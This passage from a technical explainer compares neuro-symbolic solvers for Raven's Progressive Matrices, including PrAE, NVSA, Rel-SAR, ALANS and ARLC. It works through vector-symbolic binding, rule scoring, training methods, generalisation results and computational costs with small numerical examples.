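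More objects also mean more computation. A 3×3 grid has 511 non-empty arrangements, compared with 15 for a 2×2 grid, and PrAE's backend has to consider combinations of arrangements across panels to find a rule for position. The original PrAE restricts this search to save time. Hersche and colleagues removed the restrictions, supplied the true attributes and timed the backend on 2,000 puzzles, which took about a minute for 2x2Grid and 10.7 days for 3x3Grid. Zhang and colleagues could not train PrAE on 3x3Grid because of the computation required. They suggest that a backend working with definite values might help, but they expect such a system to be hard to train end to end.

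### One vector for a whole panel

PrAE separates objects by processing one region of the panel at a time. NVSA's neural network, a ResNet-18, processes the whole panel at once, so it needs another way to avoid mixing up the objects' attributes.

Suppose a network has four output units, for red, blue, square and triangle. A red square turns on two of them, and a blue triangle turns on the other two. If both objects are present, all four units are on, but a red triangle and a blue square would produce the same output. The output shows which attributes are present but not which belong together. Hersche and colleagues call this the binding problem and solve it with a vector-symbolic architecture.

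In NVSA's frontend, each attribute value gets its own random vector of 512 entries, each either +1 or −1. The similarity of two vectors is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated, and with so many entries any two random vectors are almost certain to be nearly unrelated. Two operations combine them:

- Binding (⊙) multiplies two vectors entry by entry. For example, if red is (+1, −1, +1, +1) and square is (−1, −1, +1, −1), then red ⊙ square is (−1, +1, +1, −1). With long vectors, the result resembles neither input. Binding it with red a second time gives back square, because every entry of red multiplied by itself is 1.
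- Bundling (+) adds vectors entry by entry and keeps only the signs. The result resembles each of its inputs.

The panel with both objects then becomes

panel = (red ⊙ square) + (blue ⊙ triangle).

To find out which shape is red, one binds the panel with red:

red ⊙ panel ≈ square + (red ⊙ blue ⊙ triangle).

The part in brackets resembles none of the shape vectors and acts as noise, so the closest shape is the square. Binding the panel with blue gives the triangle in the same way. A panel with a red triangle and a blue square contains the same four values but would have a different vector.

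For RAVEN, Hersche and colleagues represent each object by binding four vectors, one each for its type, size, colour and position. Five types, six sizes, ten colours and 22 positions give 6,600 combinations. They store a vector for each combination in a dictionary, which stays fixed while the network learns to turn a picture into the bundle of its objects' vectors. The bundle takes up only 512 numbers, even for a panel of nine objects.

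NVSA then compares the network's output with all 6,600 dictionary entries. To estimate how likely the object in a given cell is to be a triangle, it adds up the positive similarities of all entries for triangles in that cell, whatever their size and colour. It does the same for the other types and converts the totals into probabilities. It then summarises the panel much as PrAE does, so the backend again receives probabilities for position, number, type, size and colour.

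This frontend is very accurate on familiar kinds of panels. After training on the true attributes, it got every attribute of every object right in 99.8% of RAVEN's test panels, against 85.3% for PrAE's network with the same kind of training. On 3x3Grid, the figures were 98.6% and 74.0%. While checking the frontend's output, Hersche and colleagues found that in 42% of Out-InGrid panels, some squares have different recorded sizes but look identical because the image resolution is too low. They merged those sizes when measuring accuracy.

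Binding the vectors can solve simple analogies without a backend. Suppose panel A has a small square and panel B has a large pentagon of the same colour in the same place. Binding A with B cancels the colour and the position, because each appears twice, and leaves a vector for "small square to large pentagon". Binding that vector with a third panel, which has a small square somewhere else, gives a large pentagon in the new place. Hersche and colleagues generated 6,000 analogies of this kind and solved all of them using the network's output vectors.

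### Numbers as vectors

Random vectors suit shapes better than numbers. If 1, 2 and 3 have unrelated vectors, nothing about the vectors reflects the fact that 1 + 2 = 3. A method called fractional power encoding solves this. It starts from one random base vector e, and the vector for a value v is e bound to itself v times, written eᵛ. The vector for 3 is thus e ⊙ e ⊙ e. Binding the vectors for two values adds the values:

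eᵛ ⊙ eʷ = eᵛ⁺ʷ.

This does not work with vectors of +1 and −1, because binding such a vector to itself gives a vector of ones. NVSA therefore uses a different kind of vector in its backend, where it does arithmetic. For example, if each entry is an angle and binding adds the angles, an entry that is 40° in e is 80° for the value 2 and 120° for the value 3. Binding the vectors for 1 and 2 adds 40° and 80°, which gives the 120° entry for 3. Values between whole numbers also have vectors, so the entry for 2.5 is 100°.

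A later model, Rel-SAR, uses these in-between values. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced it as a successor to NVSA in *Systematic Abductive Reasoning via Diverse Relation Representations in Vector-symbolic Architecture*. The paper appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems* in 2026, according to the blog post *Systematic Abductive Reasoning for Raven Puzzles* (2026). To represent the number of objects in a panel, Rel-SAR adds up the presence probabilities and uses the total as the exponent. For the panel above, the total is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 1.85, so the panel gets the vector e^1.85, which is close to the vector for 2.

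This takes far less computation than going through every arrangement, but it loses some of the information that PrAE keeps. The presence probabilities of four cells add up to 2 both when each is 0.5 and when two cells are certainly full and two are certainly empty. PrAE's formula distinguishes these cases, giving P(Number = 2) = 0.375 in the first (0.4 once the empty panel is excluded) and 1 in the second.

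### Combinations absent from training

A frontend for unfamiliar puzzles should recognise familiar values in new combinations. Hersche and colleagues tested this on 2x2Grid panels with a single object, again training the frontend on the true attributes. In their simplest illustration, the training panels have objects of any type in the first cell and triangles in any cell, and the test panels have the other types in the other three cells. So the frontend has been trained on squares and on objects in the fourth cell, but never on a square in the fourth cell. The actual tests covered all six pairs of attributes, and each left 30% to 40% of the possible objects out of training.

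NVSA's frontend scored 0% on all six. A second way of dividing the combinations between training and testing also gave 0% throughout.

The dictionary causes this failure. The vector for a square in the fourth cell is built from the vector for a square, but binding makes it unrelated to the vectors for squares in other cells. Training increases the output's similarity to the right dictionary entry and reduces its similarity to all the others. The entries for the missing combinations are never right during training, so the network only learns to make its output less similar to them. In effect, it learns a separate category for every combination. This resembles the problem that Fodor and Pylyshyn saw in "girl-as-agent", except that here the symbols do have parts, but the network's training doesn't make use of them.

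Hersche and colleagues therefore tried another encoding, which gives each attribute a key, a random vector that serves as a label:

object = (type key ⊙ type) + (size key ⊙ size) + (colour key ⊙ colour) + (position key ⊙ position).

Binding the object with the colour key recovers its colour, whatever its other values are. Different colours are also no longer treated as unrelated categories, and neither are different sizes. The first and last of the ten colours have opposite vectors, and the other eight are spaced evenly between them.

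*Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices via a Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture* (Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues, 2023), a short summary of this work, reports that the new encoding generalises "up to 72%". That figure is for the best of the six pairs. The average was 25%, and two pairs stayed at 0%.

Sun and colleagues repeated the test with Rel-SAR's frontend, a larger network (ResNet-50) that outputs a vector of 3,000 numbers. It too uses keys for type, size and colour, and then binds each object to its position. They tested it once with random vectors for the values and once with vectors that are similar for neighbouring values.

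| Attributes in new combinations | NVSA, first encoding | NVSA, changed encoding | Rel-SAR, random values | Rel-SAR, similar neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and type | 0% | 72.0% | 0% | 89.5% |
| Colour and size | 0% | 29.3% | 0% | 82.6% |
| Colour and position | 0% | 34.8% | 0% | 73.5% |
| Position and size | 0% | 15.1% | 0% | 31.4% |
| Position and type | 0% | 0% | 0% | 26.8% |
| Size and type | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13.9% |

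The two Rel-SAR columns differ only in their value vectors, so comparing them is more informative than the comparison with NVSA. Hersche and colleagues changed two things at once, so their result does not show which change helped. Rel-SAR with random values has separate keys for colour and size but still scores 0% on that pair, so separate keys alone are evidently not enough. Giving neighbouring values similar vectors raised the average over the six pairs from 0% to 53%.

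In fractional power encoding, this similarity depends on the angles chosen for the base vector. When the entries are angles, the similarity of the vectors for v and w is the average of cos((v − w)θ) over the angles θ in the base vector. If those angles are spread evenly around the circle, the average is about zero for any two different whole numbers, so 4 is no more similar to 5 than to 9. Sun and colleagues instead made the similarity follow a bell curve, which requires base angles that cluster around zero. For example, with a standard deviation of half a radian (about 29°), the similarity is 0.88 for neighbouring values, 0.61 for values two apart and 0.04 for values five apart.

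Using similar vectors for neighbouring values helps because the network can apply what it learns about one value to the next. With random vectors, a slightly darker object requires a completely different output, so training on colours 4 and 6 teaches the network nothing about colour 5. If neighbouring values have similar vectors, the output for colour 5 should lie between the other two. A network that has learned how its output should shift as objects get darker can then apply this to an object whose size and colour never occurred together in training.

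Sun and colleagues suggest that the model scored 13.9% on size and type because shapes have no such order. This can't be the whole explanation, because type is also in the highest-scoring pair. In both models, every pair that includes colour scores higher than every pair that doesn't. This is probably because colour is just the shade of the fill, whereas type, size and position all affect which pixels the object covers, so they are harder to tell apart in new combinations. Hersche and colleagues similarly suspect that the spatial structure of the network's filters caused their two zeros.

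The version of Rel-SAR's frontend that identifies 99.99% of RAVEN's panels correctly is the one that scored 0% on new combinations. Sun and colleagues use this version for ordinary puzzles because its random vectors make panels easier for the network to encode. They then translate the values into vectors suited to arithmetic.

Both groups also tested panels with more objects than the frontend had been trained on. After training on single objects in a 2×2 grid, NVSA's frontend, with its original encoding, got 92.4% of panels with two objects entirely right, 68.1% with three and 19.3% with four. Rel-SAR's got 0.3% right with two objects and none with more, because it had learned that every panel contains exactly one. After panels with two objects were added to the training, NVSA's frontend scored about 97% on panels with three or four objects, and Rel-SAR's scored 100%. In a 3×3 grid, Rel-SAR's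 frontend needed training on panels with up to three objects before it could handle all nine. NVSA's got only 67.8% of full grids right, even after training on panels with up to four objects.

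## The backend with a fixed rule list: inferring a rule and applying it

The backends of PrAE and NVSA receive the same kind of panel description, and both choose rules from a list that their designers wrote. PrAE tests the rules by going through the possible values, whereas NVSA replaces most of that search with vector arithmetic.

### Scoring the rules

For every attribute, PrAE's backend works out how well each rule on the list explains the eight context panels. Zhang and colleagues define the probability of a rule r as

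P(r | context) ∝ Σ Π P(s_i = S_i),

where S assigns one value to each of the eight panels and s_i is the value in panel i. The product runs over the panels, and the sum runs over all the assignments that obey the rule. The sign ∝ means that the backend rescales the scores so that those of all the rules add up to 1. If the frontend were certain about every panel, only one assignment would have any probability, so each rule would score 1 or 0 before rescaling, depending on whether it fitted.

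Take the number attribute in the running example, with rows (1,2,3), (1,3,4) and (1,2,?). Suppose that the frontend gives each panel's true count a probability of 0.9 and one neighbouring count 0.1:

| Row | Left panel | Middle panel | Right panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 (0.9) or 2 (0.1) | 2 (0.9) or 3 (0.1) | 3 (0.9) or 4 (0.1) |
| Middle | 1 (0.9) or 2 (0.1) | 3 (0.9) or 2 (0.1) | 4 (0.9) or 3 (0.1) |
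| Bottom | 1 (0.9) or 2 (0.1) | 2 (0.9) or 3 (0.1) | missing |

Three versions of the top row obey addition. The true one, (1,2,3), has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, while (1,3,4) and (2,2,4) have 0.009 each, so the total is 0.747. The middle row gives the same total. In the bottom row, the counts in the two known panels only have to add up to a possible answer, which means at most four, and this has probability 0.99. Multiplying the probabilities for the three rows gives 0.552.

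Progression by one does almost as well in the top row, where the probabilities of (1,2,3) and (2,3,4) add up to 0.730. In the middle row, it fits only if at least one panel was misread. If the left panel has two figures, the row is (2,3,4), with probability 0.081. If the other two panels were both misread, the row is (1,2,3), with probability 0.009.

| Rule | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row | Product | After rescaling |
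|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.747 | 0.747 | 0.990 | 0.552 | 91% |
| Progression by one | 0.730 | 0.090 | 0.820 | 0.054 | 9% |

The other six rule variants score zero because no combination of the listed counts fits them. Distribute three, for instance, requires each row to contain the same three values in a different order, which is impossible with these readings. The top row hardly distinguishes addition from progression, so nearly all of the evidence for addition comes from the middle row.

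The backend did the calculation row by row, which Zhang and colleagues recommend because it saves work. With up to four figures per panel, addition allows six combinations of values in each row. Enumerating whole grids would require 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 assignments, but summing over each row's combinations and then multiplying the three sums takes only 18 terms and gives the same result. This shortcut fails for distribute three because the three rows must share the same values, so the backend can't treat them separately. Distribute three therefore needs by far the most computation of any rule when an attribute has many possible values.

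### From the rule to an answer

When PrAE is tested, its backend applies the most probable rule. Since the last row's values are uncertain, the result is again a set of probabilities. For addition, the probability that the missing panel has v figures is

P(s₃ = v) ∝ Σ P(s₁ = m) P(s₂ = l),

where the sum runs over all pairs of counts m and l that add up to v. Three figures can come only from 1 + 2, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Four figures can come from 1 + 3 or from 2 + 2, with 0.09 each. The remaining 0.01 belongs to 2 + 3, which exceeds the maximum of four figures. After rescaling, the prediction is three figures with probability 0.818 and four with 0.182. It is less certain than either of the panels it came from, because a mistake in either one would change the sum.

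The backend then compares this prediction with the frontend's description of each candidate, using a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q, it is

D(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(v) log( P(v) / M(v) ) + ½ Σ Q(v) log( Q(v) / M(v) ),

where M is the average of P and Q and the sums run over the values v. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical. If they have no values in common, it reaches its maximum, which is 0.693 with natural logarithms. Suppose that the frontend is again 90% sure of each candidate's count:

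| Candidate's description | Divergence from the prediction |
|---|---|
| 3 figures (0.9) or 4 (0.1) | 0.007 |
| 4 figures (0.9) or 3 (0.1) | 0.290 |
| 1 figure (0.9) or 2 (0.1) | 0.693 |

The backend does the same for the other attributes, adds up the divergences for each candidate, and chooses the candidate with the lowest total. Several candidates may have three figures, in which case the choice between them depends on type, size and colour.

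PrAE predicts the missing panel and can therefore draw it, whereas WReN and CoPINet can only score the candidates they receive. Zhang and colleagues sampled attribute values from PrAE's predictions and passed them to the program that draws RAVEN's puzzles. One of the panels differed from the official answer, but only in the rotation of its objects, which no rule governs.

The same order of steps protects the model from the flaw in RAVEN's answer sets, because a candidate's total does not depend on the other candidates. NVSA selects its answer in the same way. Hersche and colleagues trained it only on RAVEN, with the flawed answer sets, and it did no worse on I-RAVEN than on RAVEN.

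### Training the frontend through the rules

The rules in PrAE's backend are fixed, so training changes only the neural network in the frontend. The main training signal is the correct answer. The model converts each candidate's total divergence d into a probability proportional to exp(−d), so closer matches get higher probabilities. Training reduces the answer loss, which is the negative logarithm of the correct candidate's probability.

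Always applying the most probable rule would block learning, just as passing on only definite attribute values would. During training, PrAE therefore picks rules at random according to their probabilities. In the example, it would apply addition 91% of the time and progression 9% of the time. It then learns from the outcome using REINFORCE, a method Ronald Williams published in 1992 that is common in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error.

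NVSA trains in much the same way, and Hersche and colleagues write out a single step:

θ ← θ − β ( ∇ℓ + ℓ ∇log P(sampled rule) − ∇log P(true rule) ).

Here θ is the network's parameters, β is the step size, ℓ is the answer loss, and ∇ is the direction of a quantity's fastest increase. The ∇ℓ term improves the match with the right candidate under the sampled rule. The middle term is REINFORCE, which makes the sampled rule less probable in proportion to the resulting loss, so rules that lead to bad predictions lose more probability than rules that lead to good ones. The last term makes the true rule more probable and requires someone to tell the model which rule that is.

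The running example shows why the answer alone can be a poor training signal. Had the backend sampled progression instead of addition, it would have added one to the count in the eighth panel and predicted three figures with probability 0.9 and four with 0.1. This matches the description of a three-figure candidate exactly, so the divergence is 0, compared with 0.007 under addition. The divergence from the four-figure candidate also rises, from 0.290 to 0.368. The wrong rule therefore has a slightly lower answer loss than the right one on this puzzle. Training would have to correct the error using other puzzles, in which progression and addition lead to different answers.

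The rule labels avoid this problem. For every attribute, PrAE adds a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the true rule's probability, multiplied by a weight. With addition at 91%, that loss is 0.093. The network can reduce it further only by making progression less plausible, and most of progression's score depends on the possibility that the left panel of the middle row has two figures. The label "addition" therefore pushes the network towards reading one figure in that panel, even though its count has no label.

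Zhang and colleagues added these labels because PrAE had difficulty learning from the answer loss alone. Early in training, the network's descriptions of the objects are meaningless. The backend both infers rules from these descriptions and applies the rules to them, so whether the answer is right gives very little information about what the network should change. A rule label gives more direct information. For example, if the rule for size is constant, the objects in the three panels of a row must be the same size.

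So PrAE does learn "without any visual attribute annotations", but it does not learn from answers alone. Zhang and colleagues justify omitting attribute labels by citing research on people in the Amazon who could solve the puzzles without schooling in such attributes. Presumably nobody told those people the rules either, so the comparison supports training with less supervision than PrAE received.

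The order of training also mattered. In preliminary experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that the network had to detect early on whether a region contained an object. This makes sense because the probabilities for number and position come entirely from those detections, and the summaries of type, size and colour depend on them too. PrAE therefore has a three-stage curriculum:

1. Train only the part of the network that detects objects.
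2. Freeze that part and train the parts that identify type, size and colour.
3. Train the whole network together, using REINFORCE.

By the last stage of training, every part of the network has a reasonable starting point. Zhang and colleagues noticed that training without the rule labels could then make the network's attribute predictions more accurate. So the labels seem to matter most at the beginning, when the answer loss is least informative.

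Hersche and colleagues started NVSA's network from a ResNet-18 already trained to recognise photographs, and trained a separate copy of the model for each configuration.

### Addition without a search

NVSA's backend turns each set of probabilities into one vector. For the number attribute, it uses the encoding described in the previous section, in which eᵏ is the vector for the count k and binding two vectors adds their counts. The vector for a panel is

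a = Σ P(k) eᵏ,

so a panel that has one figure with probability 0.9 and two with probability 0.1 becomes 0.9e¹ + 0.1e². To test a row for addition, NVSA binds the vectors for the left and middle panels and measures how similar the result is to the vector for the right panel. Binding and similarity both work term by term on sums, so

sim(a₁ ⊙ a₂, a₃) = Σ P₁(k) P₂(l) P₃(m) sim(eᵏ⁺ˡ, eᵐ),

where the sum runs over all combinations of the three counts. The last factor is 1 if k + l = m, because the two vectors are then identical. Otherwise the vectors are unrelated and their similarity is about 0. Only the combinations that obey addition remain:

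sim(a₁ ⊙ a₂, a₃) ≈ Σ P₁(k) P₂(l) P₃(k + l).

This is the sum that PrAE calculates for a row, so for the top row of the example it is about 0.747. NVSA computes it with one binding and one comparison, without listing the combinations. It then multiplies the similarities for the top two rows by a third factor for whether the bottom row's sum is within the allowed range. That factor is 0.99 here, so the score for addition is about 0.552, as in PrAE.

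The approximation improves with the length of the vectors. NVSA's vectors have 1,024 entries, divided into four blocks of 256, and the vector for a single value has one 1 in each block and zeros elsewhere. Binding adds the positions of the 1s block by block, wrapping around to the start of the block when the sum passes its end. Since unrelated vectors can be slightly similar by chance, the backend treats any similarity below 0.05 as zero.

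To apply the rule, NVSA binds the two known panels of the bottom row and compares the result with the vectors for 1, 2, 3 and 4. The similarities are about 0, 0, 0.81 and 0.18. Rescaling them gives the same prediction as PrAE.

The distribute-three rule benefits much more. On a 3×3 grid, position has 511 possible values. There are about 22 million ways to choose three of them and twelve ways to arrange three values so that every row and column contains all of them, so an exhaustive search has to consider about 265 million cases. NVSA instead binds the three vectors in each row. Like multiplication, binding doesn't depend on order, so two rows with the same values produce the same vector. The backend checks that the top two rows match, that the first two columns match, and that the panels within a row differ. To find the missing value, it removes the bottom row's two known vectors from the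 product for a complete row.

Some of NVSA's tests do not reproduce PrAE's calculation. For progression, NVSA compares the panels two at a time and multiplies the results, so it counts the same panel more than once. In the running example, progression by one therefore scores about 0.011 in NVSA and 0.054 in PrAE. Both backends choose addition, but NVSA appears more certain of it from the same panel descriptions. The scores are thus useful for ranking rules but do not reliably estimate how likely a rule is to be correct. NVSA also falls back on calculating directly with the probabilities when it tests position for progression or arithmetic, because RAVEN defines those rules on the pattern of full and empty cells instead of on a single number.

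### What the search costs

Hersche and colleagues supplied the true attributes of 2,000 puzzles and timed NVSA against two versions of PrAE. The original PrAE skips part of the search, and the other version is unrestricted.

| Backend | 2x2Grid | 3x3Grid | Out-InGrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrAE, original | 94.67% in 1.0 min | 94.21% in 648.1 min | 95.68% in 1.4 min |
| PrAE, unrestricted | 98.82% in 1.1 min | 97.50% in 15,408.5 min | 99.22% in 2.2 min |
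| NVSA | 99.19% in 12.6 min | 96.89% in 63.2 min | 99.55% in 18.5 min |

On 3x3Grid, NVSA was almost as accurate as PrAE's unrestricted search and 244 times as fast, taking about two seconds per puzzle instead of almost eight minutes. These times are for CPUs, because the unrestricted search needed over 53 GB of memory, more than the graphics card's 32 GB. NVSA needed less than 10 GB.

On the two smaller grids, however, NVSA was slower, by a factor of about eleven on 2x2Grid and eight on Out-InGrid. Going through 15 possible positions takes very little time, whereas handling vectors of 1,024 entries takes time even when there are few values to represent. Hersche and colleagues' headline claim that NVSA reasons two orders of magnitude faster therefore applies only to the largest grid.

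Even with vectors, the reasoning takes up most of the running time. *Towards Efficient Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2024), a study of how such models use computer hardware, attributes 92.1% of NVSA's running time and 80.5% of PrAE's to the symbolic part. *CogSys* (2025) reports a similar 87% for NVSA, although the symbolic part performs only 19% of the arithmetic. Graphics cards are built for the large, regular calculations of neural networks, and the symbolic steps leave most of the cards' arithmetic units idle. These steps also have to wait for the frontend to finish. In systems that must respond immediately, the small symbolic program may therefore be a bigger obstacle than the neural network.

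Misread pictures can't explain any of the errors in the accuracy figures. The original PrAE loses about four percentage points on 2x2Grid and three on 3x3Grid by skipping part of the search. Even the unrestricted version gets 2.5% of the 3x3Grid puzzles wrong. Some of these may have context panels that fit two rules with different answers. The simple solver that scored 100% on RAVEN could settle such cases because it looked for the candidate that satisfied the most constraints. PrAE and NVSA select a rule before they consider the candidates, which prevents them from exploiting the flawed answer sets but also from using the candidates as legitimate evidence.

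### What the designer supplies

Each model's designers decide most of what a solution can look like before the model processes any puzzles. They supply the attributes and all their possible values, including the possible numbers and positions of objects for each configuration. NVSA's backend also receives the configuration, so it does not have to work out whether a panel contains a 2×2 or a 3×3 grid. The designers specify that rules apply along rows and that each attribute follows one rule at a time. They also write every rule twice, once as a test of whether the context panels obey it and once as a procedure for calculating the missing value.

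The backend only has to recognise which of the known rules is present. In the doctoral thesis *Few-shot Concept Induction through Lenses of Intelligence Quotient Tests*, PrAE's first author, Zhang (2022), concedes that the model "essentially turns the induction problem into abduction problem" by relying on explicit knowledge. The original PrAE paper likewise describes an ideal method as one that could work out the hidden rules by itself.

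PrAE's scores always add up to 1 across the listed rules, so it cannot conclude that none of them fits. Suppose a puzzle follows an unlisted rule in which the third panel always has as many figures as the fuller of the first two, as in (1,2,2), (1,3,3) and (2,1,?). The answer is 2, and a person might find the pattern without having met it before. But if PrAE's frontend assigns a small probability to the middle panels of the first two rows having one figure fewer, the rows could be (1,1,2) and (1,2,3). Addition could then come out as the most probable rule, and the backend would predict three figures.

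## Backends that learn the rules

PrAE can only recognise rules that its designers already know. Later backends replace the list of predefined rules with a general formula and learn the specifics from data.

A backend that "learns rules" may, however, only learn to recognise rules it was given. Shah, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge-based Analogical Reasoning in Neuro-symbolic Latent Spaces*, kept the list of rules and trained a separate neural network for each pair of attribute and rule, such as size and progression, to detect whether a row obeys that rule. To answer a puzzle, the model places each candidate in the bottom row and adds up the probabilities that the rules found in the top rows hold there too.

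In five of the seven configurations, replacing the symbolic rules with learned networks reduced accuracy more than errors in reading the images did. When Shah and colleagues gave these networks the true attributes, the model solved 94.6% of the Center puzzles and 62.2% of the 2x2Grid puzzles. When they extracted the attributes from images and used an ordinary symbolic search instead, it solved 97.3% and 88.4%. Each network recognised a named rule, so the model could not find a rule that its designers had left out.

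### A matrix for every value

ALANS, the ALgebra-Aware Neuro-Semi-Symbolic learner, constructs a rule for each puzzle. It comes from the same paper as the tests of systematicity, productivity and localism. It uses PrAE's frontend, but its backend has no definition of addition. Zhang and colleagues based the backend on Giuseppe Peano's construction of the whole numbers, which starts with zero and repeatedly applies a "successor" operation to get the next number.

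In ALANS, zero is a matrix M₀ (a square table of numbers), and taking the successor means multiplying by another matrix, M. The matrix for the value k is

V(k) = Mᵏ M₀.

The model learns separate matrices M₀ and M for each attribute. Because every value of an attribute comes from these two matrices, the step from 1 to 2 is the same multiplication as the step from 3 to 4. When Zhang and colleagues instead gave every value an unrelated matrix, generalisation worsened, with average accuracy on rules held out of training falling from 65.4% to 45.2% on puzzles with I-RAVEN-style answer candidates.

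A rule with two inputs is a further matrix T, called an operator, that combines the left and middle panels of a row to give the right one. ALANS finds T by minimising

loss(T) = Σ E‖ V(left) T V(middle) − V(right) ‖² + λ‖T‖²,

where the sum runs over the top two rows. The symbol E stands for an average over the frontend's probabilities, and ‖ ‖² adds up the squares of a matrix's entries. The last term, weighted by λ, discourages large operators. This is regularised linear regression, a standard method with an exact solution, so ALANS can solve it afresh for every puzzle.

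The smallest possible case uses 1×1 matrices, which are just ordinary numbers. Suppose that M₀ = 1 and M = 2, so the counts 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 2, 4, 8 and 16. In the running example, the top row (1,2,3) requires 2 × T × 4 = 8, and the middle row (1,3,4) requires 2 × T × 8 = 16. Both hold if T = 1. With λ = 1, the loss is

(8T − 8)² + (16T − 16)² + T²,

which is smallest at T = 320/321, or about 0.997. For the bottom row, (1,2,?), ALANS multiplies 2 × 0.997 × 4 to get 7.98. It gives each possible value k a probability proportional to exp(−‖prediction − V(k)‖²). Since 7.98 is very close to 8, nearly all the probability goes to three figures.

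ALANS must also infer the type of relation. It finds the best operator for relations with one, two and three inputs, then weights each type by exp(−loss). In the toy case, a progression would need a single multiplier that turns each panel into the next. The best such multiplier leaves a loss of 19.6, compared with 1.0 for the two-input operator, so the odds against progression are over 100 million to one.

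This flexibility could help with the unlisted rule from the end of the previous section, where the third panel has as many figures as the fuller of the first two. The rows were (1,2,2), (1,3,3) and (2,1,?). In the toy encoding, both complete rows fit T = ½, because 2 × ½ × 4 = 4 and 2 × ½ × 8 = 8. The bottom row gives 4 × ½ × 2 = 4, which stands for two figures, the right answer. But T = ½ means "add the counts and subtract one", which is not the intended rule and only happens to give the same answers in these three rows. If the bottom row were (2,2,?), the intended answer would be 2 and the operator would give 3. A person who saw only two complete rows could make the same mistake.

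Working the rule out from uncertain panels can also distort it, which a fixed list avoids. Suppose the frontend assigns only 90% probability to the correct count in each panel, as in the previous section's example. The best T in the toy case then falls from 0.997 to 0.81, which amounts to adding the counts and subtracting about 0.3. The answer is still three, but the rule is no longer exact addition, whereas PrAE would account for the uncertainty in the counts and still apply exact addition. Zhang and colleagues observe that averaging over uncertain values adds noise even when the most probable value is right for every panel, so the frontend also needs to assign those values high probability.

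ALANS makes mistakes even without this noise. With perfect perception, it solved 93.5% of the I-RAVEN puzzles overall, and 83% to 90% of those in the three configurations with grids. Given the true attributes, NVSA's handwritten rules did clearly better on the same configurations.

ALANS is also trained with partial rule labels, which give the type of relation that applies to each attribute but not the operator. Like PrAE, it needs this extra signal to learn meaningful attributes from images without attribute labels. Zhang and colleagues found that PrAE's three-stage curriculum was crucial as well.

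### Rules as slots to fill

Learn-VRF, which *Probabilistic Abduction for Visual Abstract Reasoning via Learning Rules in Vector-symbolic Architectures* (2024) introduced, builds on NVSA's vectors instead of matrices. In the encoding described earlier, binding two vectors adds their values. The reverse operation, unbinding (⊘), subtracts them. All the rules on RAVEN's list can be written with these two operations, apart from some that govern position. Learn-VRF therefore starts from a template with six slots:

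rule = (c₁ ⊙ c₂ ⊙ c₃) ⊘ (c₄ ⊙ c₅ ⊙ c₆).

Each slot can hold the vector of a context panel or the vector for zero, which leaves the result unchanged. Learning a rule means choosing what goes in each slot. For arithmetic plus, c₁ holds the row's left panel, c₂ holds the middle panel and the other four slots hold zero. In the running example, this gives e¹ ⊙ e² = e³ for the bottom row.

Each slot holds a weighted mixture of all the options, so that training can adjust the choice gradually. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Early in training, c₁ might be 20% left panel, 15% middle panel and so on. If training goes well, one weight in each slot grows close to 1, and a person can then read off the rule.

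Learn-VRF ties each slot to a fixed place in the grid, such as the left panel of the bottom row. A subtraction rule for the bottom row therefore can't be applied to the top row, so the model has to learn three sets of rules, one per row. The sets for the top two rows determine how much weight each rule gets, and the set for the bottom row makes the prediction. Nothing forces the three versions of a rule to express the same relation. Rule 2 might be addition in the upper sets and progression in the bottom one, so evidence for addition would make the model apply progression.

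*Towards Learning Abductive Reasoning using VSA Distributed Representations* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2024) introduced a successor, ARLC (Abductive Rule Learner with Context-awareness), that removed this problem. ARLC's slots are defined relative to the row it is predicting. The known panels of that row are x₁ and x₂, and five panels from the other two rows are o₁ to o₅. The rule x₁ + x₂ then means the same thing in every row, so one set of rules is enough.

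Going from three sets to one cut learned parameters by 66%. A reader also has a third as many rules to inspect and knows that ARLC applies the same rule it tested on the upper rows. ARLC cut even more parameters by handling number and position separately. Learn-VRF had combined them using learned vectors that made up 81% of its parameters.

ARLC doubles the number of slots to twelve, six for adding and six for subtracting. Each slot has eight weights, one each for x₁, x₂, the five other panels and zero. All attributes share the same five rules, so ARLC has 5 × 12 × 8 = 480 parameters, compared with about 20,000 for Learn-VRF.

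Designers can also fill in the slots by hand. Hersche and colleagues list the following rules for the version of ARLC in their later comparison with language models, where o₁, o₂ and o₃ are the panels of a complete row:

| Rule | Prediction for the third panel | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | x₁ | (1,1,?) gives 1 |
| Progression | x₂ + x₂ − x₁ | (1,2,?) gives 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 |
| Arithmetic plus | x₁ + x₂ | (1,2,?) gives 1 + 2 = 3 |
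| Arithmetic minus | x₁ − x₂ | (4,1,?) gives 4 − 1 = 3 |
| Distribute three | o₁ + o₂ + o₃ − x₁ − x₂ | (1,2,4) and (2,4,?) give 7 − 6 = 1 |

The progression formula works for steps of any size, including the zero step of a constant row, so ARLC needs only four programmed rules.

### Executing a rule and selecting it

To choose among its rules, ARLC applies each one to the top two rows and compares the predictions with the actual third panels. A rule gets up to one point per row, depending on how similar the predicted vector is to the actual one. In the running example, addition gets both points, while progression gets one because it predicts 5 instead of 4 in the middle row. ARLC then turns the scores into weights and uses them to mix the rules' predictions for the bottom row. According to Camposampiero and colleagues, mixing works better than picking one rule at random according to the weights.

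This procedure can fail even when the right rule is in the set. Camposampiero and colleagues give an example in which the colours follow addition:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Middle row | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Bottom row | 3 | 2 | ? |

Addition and the distribute-three formula both correctly predict 9 as the last value in each complete row. For the top row, distribute three takes the sum of the middle row, 6 + 3 + 9 = 18, and subtracts 9 and 0. For the middle row, it takes the sum of the top row, 9 + 0 + 9 = 18, and subtracts 6 and 3. Both rules therefore receive full marks, although the rows don't contain the same three colours. In the bottom row, addition predicts 5 and distribute three predicts 13.

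The rule set contains a rule that gives the right answer when executed, but the scores used for selection do not identify that rule. The distribute-three formula checks only whether the rows have equal sums, which is necessary but not sufficient for the rule. PrAE and NVSA avoid this problem because their handwritten tests for distribute three check more than the sums.

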